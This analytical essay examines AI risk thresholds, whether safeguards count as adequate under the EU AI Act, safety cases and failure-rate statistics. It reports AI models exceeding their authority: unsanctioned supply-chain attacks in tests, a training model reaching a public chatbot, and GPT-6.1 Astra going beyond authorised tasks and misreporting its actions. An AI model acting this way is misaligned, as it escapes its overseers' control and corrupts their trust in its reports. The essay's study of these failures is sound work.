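By 1 September it had replaced "cannot rule out" with a positive finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that version, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unreported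 flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when a user opened a file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark because Astra did what the threshold describes. But the threshold requires attacks on "many" critical systems, at every level of severity and without human intervention, and two published examples alone don't demonstrate that. OpenAI's experts had to infer the rest, which seems reasonable given how well defended those two targets are.

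It is less clear whether OpenAI's response to the finding complied with its Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, continued others under tighter controls, and released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. This complies with the framework only if the controls introduced in those weeks count as specifying adequate safeguards. Stein-Perlman had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had still not specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

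Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at CB-1 but not at CB-2. In its system cards, Anthropic uses these labels for its policy's thresholds on known (CB-1) and new (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons. To reach CB-2, a model would have to let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs do work, from designing a weapon to spreading it, that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

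No responsible tester can directly check whether a model could help develop a new weapon, because a complete test would mean developing one. Testers have to examine harmless parts of the process and ask specialists whether the model could replace them. In contrast, a company can test a browser attack by carrying it out on its own computer and then reporting the flaw. A finding that a model can carry out cyberattacks can therefore rest on a demonstration, while a finding that it can't help develop new weapons depends much more on expert opinion.

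### Who should draw the line

The companies write these thresholds, measure their own models against them and can revise them when a model gets close, so outsiders have little reason to trust the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework a month earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

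Anthropic's record is similar. It split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and four months later it judged Opus 5.5 to be below that threshold. This sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic did anything improper, but outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the earlier version of the threshold. Anthropic could show whether it would have by publishing its judgement under both versions.

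Some revisions drop a category of danger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it said the category didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. The first version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reasoning unconvincing and argued that developers are still responsible even if society also needs to respond to persuasive AI. Competition can also lower requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

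The companies' best reply is that they know the most about their models. They can test a model before release and without its safeguards, they know how they trained it, and hundreds of their employees use it every day. They also argue that early wording was bound to need correction. The confusion over what "doubling" meant is a fair example, and Anthropic corrected that wording within six weeks, faster than a legislature could normally amend a statute. OpenAI also put its own flagship in its highest cyber category, which contradicts the simplest version of the objection, that companies will always find their models below the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company is holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets the company's safety standards.

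Developers' knowledge of how to test for an ability justifies letting them design the tests, but it doesn't justify letting them judge the results alone or decide how much danger other people should accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to come from deliberation among companies, governments and civil society, and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds now over exact ones later. Anthropic's own policy largely concedes that developers shouldn't make these decisions alone. It says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate.

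### Risk tiers and forecasts in the EU Code

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act turns part of this voluntary practice into a commitment that the Commission can monitor. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. For the main systemic risks, the framework must define risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company sets the actual thresholds, but it must justify the tiers and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its safety margin.

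OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its framework under the Code, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The upper two cyber tiers closely follow High and Critical. Tier 3 has the same wording as Critical, so Astra is presumably already in the top tier, and OpenAI would need to add another to have one above its best model. The summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes the approach to it as exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing beforehand.

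Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. OpenAI's summary contains no such forecasts, although the full version that goes to the AI Office may.

Publishing forecasts of when models will reach each threshold would let outsiders check them. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and found one at Critical about seven months later. A February forecast that put Critical two years away would have been a sign that the company's safeguards were lagging behind its models. A forecast of six to nine months would have been a reason to trust the next one more.

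## Deciding whether safeguards are "adequate"

Capability thresholds determine when a developer needs safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards are adequate. Since 2 December 2026, the legality of some AI products in the EU has depended on that judgement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

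A provider may not put a system on the EU market if it is intended for either purpose. Most image generators aren't, so their providers break the law only if two conditions hold. The prohibited output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The provider also needs safeguards that correct any observed or reported misuse. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

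### Words that still lack a number

Recital 12 of the regulation's preamble counts safeguards as adequate when they match "state-of-the-art measures" and can be shown to prevent prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The recital doesn't specify which of these a provider needs or how well they must work.

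| Wording | What someone could measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Reproducible outcome" | How often the same request produces the output | How many times in how many attempts |
| "Significant technical modification" | The skill, time and money needed to change the system | How much is significant |
| "State-of-the-art measures" | How well comparable systems prevent the same output | Whether to compare with the best or the typical |
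| "Reliably prevent" (Article 5) | The failure rate with safeguards in place | The highest acceptable rate |
| "Sufficiently reduce" (recital 12) | The failure rate with and without safeguards | How large the reduction must be |
| "Correct observed or reported misuse" | The time from a report to a repair | The deadline |

The recital's wording is softer than the article's, and the difference could decide a case. For example, a hypothetical image generator might produce prohibited material in 80 percent of attempts without safeguards and in 2 percent with them. That 97.5 percent reduction might well be "sufficient", but 100,000 attempts would still produce 2,000 prohibited images, which is hard to describe as reliable prevention. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover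 the new bans, so William Fry considers the recitals an important source for now.

The "state of the art" is a legal standard that can change without an amendment to the law. As the best safeguards improve, each provider has to improve its own, whereas the compute threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until the Commission changes it. But the regulation doesn't define the term. If five generators produce prohibited output in 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0.2 percent of attempts on the same test, a provider at 1 percent matches the typical safeguards but not the best, and it may not know this if its competitors keep their results secret. If all five were at 5 percent, each would match the state of the art with poor safeguards. The recital avoids that outcome by also requiring prevention or a sufficient reduction, but that requirement also depends on a rate that nobody has fixed.

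Whether a correction is reasonable also depends on how the provider distributes its system. A company that runs a generator on its own website can watch for abuse and fix a weakness for every user at once. A developer that publishes a model for download can do little about the copies people already have, so it depends much more on the precautions it took before release.

### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

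Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, must make a similar judgement about much larger harms. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", a standard that also has no numerical threshold.

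The company applies its own acceptance criteria to an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but it can also be a label such as "moderate". The company must leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or people get around the safeguards.

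Before release, the company has to send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Officials can then monitor those conditions. For example, if the justification depends on nobody stealing the model, a theft would oblige the company to reconsider it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a related commitment to divide responsibility for risk within a company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Officials can therefore find out who is responsible for the judgement, but the Code contains no limit on how much risk those people may accept.

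Measurement is more useful for the Article 5 ban than for most of the Code. An image generator handles many similar requests, so a company can count failures and estimate a rate. It can't do this for catastrophic risks such as a pandemic, so it has to infer the chance of harm from tests of the components of the risk.

### What testers can measure

A failure rate is the share of test attempts in which a system does what it shouldn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such rate for OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. AISI tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards,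 so the figures show how much the safeguards have to prevent but don't measure how well they work. AISI also noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model's behaviour.

The failure rate depends on which requests are counted. If 1,000 attempts to obtain prohibited images produce 50 of them, the failure rate is 5 percent. If those attempts were among a million requests of all kinds, the rate across all requests is 0.005 percent. A provider could truthfully publish either figure, and the regulation doesn't specify which one matters.

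A generator that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero, but it also blocks lawful uses. The regulation allows these uses, including medical simulations and applications for trying on clothes, so testers also need to count wrongly blocked requests. The table compares two hypothetical settings of a filter that handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are for prohibited material.

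| Filter setting | Prohibited requests blocked | Prohibited requests that get through | Lawful requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 99% | 100 | 9,990 (0.1%) |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 10 | 99,900 (1%) |

The stricter setting stops 90 more prohibited requests but also blocks about 90,000 more lawful ones, or roughly a thousand lawful requests for each additional prohibited one. Many people would accept that tradeoff to prevent child sexual abuse material, but they might not accept it for every kind of harm. The word "reasonable" is broad enough to allow different tradeoffs for different harms.

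Testing can be legally risky because a test that finds a failure may create illegal material. Recital 13 treats red-teaming and evaluation for compliance as legitimate, but the exception depends on whether national law provides a defence. Without that defence, a company may have to stop each test before an image is generated and measure only how often its filters flag requests. It would then be using blocked requests as a proxy for prevented images, and the two can differ if some material gets past a filter that the test never ran.

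Random requests are a poor test of how well a safeguard resists skilled attackers, so testers can also record how many hours experts need to find a first failure. Laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with tools. The number of hours depends on who the experts are, what they know about the system and what equipment they have. Forty hours without a failure is weak evidence that a safeguard works if the testers had never worked on a similar system. Two companies can compare their figures only if they used equally skilled teams under the same conditions.

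When prevention fails, the harm depends on how long the failure lasts, which is the time to detect it plus the time to correct it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing in its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. The alert came well within the target, but most of the delay followed it. If a failing image filter let through 100 prohibited images an hour, the same delays would let through about 275, and halving the time to the alert would prevent only about a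 dozen of them.

Article 5 requires providers to correct "observed or reported" misuse, so the duty begins only when somebody notices the misuse. A provider with weak monitoring could therefore have less to correct. The recital partly addresses this by listing abuse detection among the possible safeguards, but it sets no time limit for detection either.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send a system 1,000 randomly chosen requests and see no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure could easily be missing from the sample. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

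(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would have been unlikely. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 failures a day.

| Random requests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
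| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column gives the test's upper bound on failures, and the actual number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million trials without a failure, which is three days of its traffic. The bound also applies only to the kind of request that the testers sampled. If all 1,000 test requests were attempts to obtain prohibited material, and users make 10,000 such attempts a day, the bound is 30 failures a day.

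The same arithmetic applies to AISI's result of zero for GPT-5.5. If the smaller set had contained 50 independent runs (a hypothetical figure), the upper bound would be 5.8 percent, close to the 6.3 percent measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could therefore be wrong to treat the zero as proof that GPT-5.5 is safer.

### People who search for failures

The bound holds only if real requests resemble the random ones in the test. That is a fair assumption about ordinary users who come across a failure by accident, but not about people who are looking for one.

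If 10 of a million possible requests defeat a safeguard, its failure rate is 0.001 percent, and a random test of 1,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of finding none of them. But a person who discovers one of the 10 can use it repeatedly, and for that person the failure rate is close to 100 percent. If the request spreads online, thousands of others can use it without searching. A larger random sample would not fix this, because the share of possible requests that defeat the safeguard is a poor guide to how often people will choose them.

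Even an unskilled user can get past a safeguard by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.3 percent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that looks reliable when measured per request can therefore fail to stop a determined user, unless the company notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

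Both the regulation and the Code cover deliberate misuse. Under recital 12, a provider must take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of its safeguards, so it can't show that they are adequate with a random test alone. It also needs results from people who tried to make them fail. These results don't give a comparable bound, because nobody can randomly sample future attackers and their ideas. After 300 expert hours without a failure, the provider knows only that one team found nothing in that time. It still has to argue that real attackers won't do better. A new version of the model or the filter can also make these results obsolete.

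### A numerical limit on risk

One way to judge whether safeguards are adequate is to set a limit on risk in advance and compare the estimated risk with it. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries do this. A company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. If the risk is above the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again until the risk is low enough. Because the company has already fixed the limit, it can't wait to see the estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

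Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit may not go ahead. If the risk is between the two limits, the company must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. British nuclear regulation works this way, with limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. The words "reasonable and adequate" in Article 5 could support a similar rule, with a maximum failure rate for every provider and a duty to reduce failures further where the cost is proportionate. Legislators may be reluctant to set a maximum rate, though, because it would look like official permission for some abuse material.

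Established risk limits vary widely, so AI regulators have no single limit to copy from elsewhere. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Testing alone can't show that a risk is as low as these industries require. To show by the method above that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would take more than 340 years to reach that total. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent backup systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is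 one in a billion.

AI developers such as OpenAI also combine safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. If three layers each miss 1 attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in a million gets through all three. But if every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, 1 in 100 gets through. Aircraft designers can reduce shared causes of failure by using separate parts and power supplies. It is much harder to know whether a model and the system that monitors it will fail on the same attacks, especially if one company trained both with similar methods.

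Koessler and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to risk thresholds for AI, which is that the risk estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst ones may be rare or unlike anything people have imagined, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

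When experts disagree, the verdict can depend on how an assessor combines their estimates. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and three experts put the risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The median estimate is a tenth of the limit. The mean is about 1 in 300, more than three times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the highest estimate.

They reply that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to commission more tests, even if nobody trusts the estimate enough to prohibit a release automatically. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, the company could divide a scenario into stages and have different assessors judge each one. This is a convincing reason to calculate risks and publish the assumptions. But this reply also means that a risk threshold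 can't yet establish whether safeguards are adequate, because people must still weigh the estimate against everything else.

### Safety cases

The other way to decide whether safeguards are adequate is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

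A safety case for an image generator might begin with the claim that the system reliably prevents prohibited output. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the filters catch nearly all direct requests, that skilled testers rarely get past them, that monitoring finds the remaining failures quickly, and that staff can repair a weakness within a day. The company would attach evidence to each claim and state its assumptions, so that a reviewer could challenge a specific step instead of disputing a general assurance. William Fry advises providers to keep an assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a process for acting on reports of misuse. These would form much of a simple safety case.

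The format can include evidence that doesn't fit into a single probability, such as expert hours or the results of an attempted break-in. But small doubts can add up to a large one. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 percent confident of each, the reviewer should be only 77 percent confident of the conclusion. The company also chooses the claims and the evidence, so it can miss a danger that nobody on its staff thought of.

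A safety case also doesn't remove the need to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves open what counts as unacceptable. A risk threshold could settle that. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to examine the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates, so the two approaches can be combined, with the safety case presenting the argument that risk is below the threshold.

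OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, OpenAI said, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but it called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

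Extending safety cases to training makes sense if a model can do damage before release, as the incident of 20 September suggests. A safety case needs different evidence at each stage. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model, because it can't yet be confident of the model's behaviour. After release, the model has far more access to the outside world, so its behaviour matters more. The same model could therefore have an adequate safety case for further training and an inadequate one for release.

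### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published that position, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports don't identify the evaluations or give a figure for the bar.

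According to Mint, Jain also said that the new model was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent model is more useful, so OpenAI gave up a benefit by holding it back.

A risk threshold would have been hard to apply. Suppose the earlier model exceeded its authority in 2 percent of tasks and the new one does so in 4 percent, and that users give the new model a million tasks a day. That makes 20,000 additional violations a day. If one in 100,000 violations causes serious harm, the new model adds 73 serious incidents a year. If one in 10 million does, it adds fewer than one. Tests can measure how often each model exceeds its authority, but the likelihood that a violation causes serious harm depends on what users ask for and what the model can access. An estimate this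 uncertain could have prompted a review by the board, as Koessler and colleagues propose, but it couldn't have settled the decision.

A safety case fits the reported evidence better. To support release, it would have to claim that the model stays within its authority and that it reports its actions truthfully. Poor results in the relevant tests would undermine both claims, even if nobody could estimate the resulting harm. Inaccurate reporting would also weaken other parts of the argument, because OpenAI monitors models partly through their written reasoning. A model that conceals what it has done may be harder to monitor, which would give the company less reason to trust its monitoring.

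But someone still had to decide which results were too poor to accept. The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a convenient standard for comparison because OpenAI had already judged it fit for release. However, using it means accepting that model's behaviour, and it attacked unauthorised targets in 29.2 percent of AISI's simulated runs without its standard safeguards.

OpenAI could make this decision without publishing a threshold because it was restraining itself. A regulator that wanted to stop the same release would have had to show that the risk was unacceptable. Under the Code, the regulator would start with the company's own criteria and justification. If those relied only on words such as "moderate", the regulator and the company could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate.

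## "Appropriate accuracy" and Europe's technical standards

Article 15 of the AI Act also uses a term without giving it a numerical value. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness is the ability to keep working when inputs are faulty, unusual or hostile. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

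In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission has explained accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". Providers must document and justify their metrics, and report accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. The Act doesn't specify what result is good enough.

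### How following a standard comes to count as compliance

EU product law leaves such gaps on purpose. A law states "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve or the risks its maker must address, and technical standards supply the detail. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

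*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a harmonised standard is made. The European Commission names the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex matches the standard's requirements to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. National standards bodies then comment on the draft during the enquiry stage, and normally hold a formal vote afterwards. The standard becomes harmonised once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

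If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" favours the provider, unlike the presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company can use its own method instead, but it then has to show that the method is adequate. Because most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance, a standard would often be the only outside benchmark applied before a product goes on sale.

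### Four choices in testing a skin-cancer detector

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use systems that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to examine what a provider must decide before calling a system accurate enough. The provider must choose metrics, decide how to combine them, find suitable test data and set a threshold. In an invented example, a company tests two detectors on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have melanoma.

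| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Melanomas missed | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 20 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 95% | 90% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 40% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | 50% | 32% |

Detector A is more accurate, yet it misses 60 percent of the cancers. A program that told everyone they were healthy would also be 95 percent accurate. Because the disease is rare, accuracy depends mostly on the results for the 950 healthy people.

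Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment equal weight. The company could instead count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. Detector A's errors then add up to 30U + 20 and Detector B's to 5U + 95, so Detector B is better if missing a melanoma is more than three times as bad as wrongly flagging a healthy person. Most patients would probably put U far above 3, but no test can determine its value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it is controversial whether anyone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

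Many developers combine precision and recall in a single F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The developer chooses β, and a higher value gives recall more influence.

| β | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Detector A scores higher at 0.5 and lower at the other two values. An auditor who saw only the combined score could not tell that Detector A misses most cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting each metric separately, though the company must then decide how strict to be about each one.

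A system's measured accuracy depends on the test data as well as the formula. Detector B finds 90 percent of melanomas and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy people. If a health service used it to screen 10,000 members of the public, 20 of whom had melanoma, it would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 998 healthy people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it flagged would have the disease, compared with 32 percent in the company's test. A test on patients at a specialist clinic could therefore be a poor guide to how the system performs in general screening.

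An average can also hide a failure in one group. Suppose 5 of the 50 melanomas were in people with dark skin and Detector B missed 4 of them. Its overall recall would still be 90 percent, but its recall would be 20 percent for this group and 98 percent for everyone else. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's recall runs from about 1 to 72 percent. Estimating recall for combinations of traits, such as older women with dark skin, would require an even larger data set.

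How good the detector has to be depends on its use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system replacing yearly check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner. Suppose dermatologists find 88 percent of melanomas and general practitioners find 60 percent. Detector B found 90 percent, but the test included only 50 melanomas, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 percent. The company has therefore shown that its system outperforms general practitioners, but not dermatologists. Article 15 doesn't specify which comparison to use or how certain the result must be.

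### Attempts to check the Act without the standards

Several groups have tried to make the Act's requirements checkable while the official standards are unfinished. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) links the Act's ethical principles to benchmarks for language models. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists checks that an assessor could carry out on any high-risk system. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) provides checks that software can run automatically.

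| | COMPL-AI | Luxembourg and Swedish mapping | Governance-as-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Language models on their own | Data, models, company processes and finished products | Systems that generate text, before and after release |
| Structure | Six principle groups and 18 technical requirements, 12 of them with benchmarks | 11 requirements, each divided into controls (inspecting procedures and safeguards) and tests (measuring behaviour) | 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules |
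| Pass mark for robustness | None | None | The provider declares one |
| Outside its measurements | Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) and explainability, among others | How accurate is accurate enough | Quality management, and whether a system is high-risk at all |

COMPL-AI measures robustness partly by checking whether a model still answers exam questions correctly when the questions are reworded or contain spelling mistakes. It measures accuracy with general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. These tests fit Article 15 poorly, because the article concerns the task a system was designed for, and a programming score is weak evidence of how well a model ranks job applicants.

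Some of COMPL-AI's scores reflect the limits of its tests more than differences between models. All 12 models in the 2024 study scored 1, the maximum, for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. Mistral-7B, a small French model, scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, helped by near-perfect scores for privacy and social well-being. Guldimann and colleagues weight every requirement equally because the Act doesn't rank them, but equal weighting is also a value judgement. They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

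The French bank BNP Paribas had similar problems when it built a dashboard on COMPL-AI's requirements. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, report that all four models they tested scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness. The bank's set-up didn't expose the probabilities that the proper test needs, so a simpler substitute ran instead. All four also scored 0.728 for privacy, because that check scanned artificial bank documents, not the models. Under the dashboard's weights, these two scores contribute about 35 points to every model's total, which ranged from 59 to 67 out of 100. The dashboard marks the substitute test, but a manager who looked only at the total would miss it. Quériaux and colleagues describe the scores as technical proxies, not legal conclusions.

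Buscemi and colleagues cover more of what a company does, but their mapping has only one check for accuracy. For that check, the assessor reviews whether the system's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned with model performance", which is called calibration. A detector that gave each of the 1,000 people in the example a 5 percent chance of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated, since 5 percent of them have it, but it could not distinguish the people who have melanoma from those who don't. The assessor also has to decide what "appropriately" means. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, so none requires measuring how often supervisors catch a mistake. Buscemi and colleagues say their mapping is not meant to be prescriptive or exhaustive.

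Of the three, only Governance-as-Code turns "appropriate" robustness into a pass mark:

T = max(F, B − d)

T, the lowest acceptable pass rate in a set of attacks on the system, is the larger of B − d and F. B is the rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, d is the largest drop it declares tolerable, and F is a floor taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 95 percent, tolerates a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 85 percent, its system must reach 92 percent. If it had claimed only 86 percent, the pass mark would have been 85. A provider can therefore lower its target by claiming less, and only the floor limits how far. Until there is a harmonised standard, the provider must also choose the source of the floor. Paul and Nandy respond by having the software record every input with its source, so that an assessor can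 challenge it. This is better than hiding the numbers in a script, although the provider still chooses them.

Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on a high-risk advisory chatbot and a marketing-text generator, and found all 12 problems that human experts had found. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours, compared with 72 for the manual audit. One problem concerned consistency over time. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks without anyone reassessing the system, and the rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent.

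The match with the experts is weak evidence that the criteria capture what the law requires, because both could rest on the same misreading. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the "failures" they report depend on their own interpretation of the Act, that two systems are too few, and that the thresholds rest on expert judgement.

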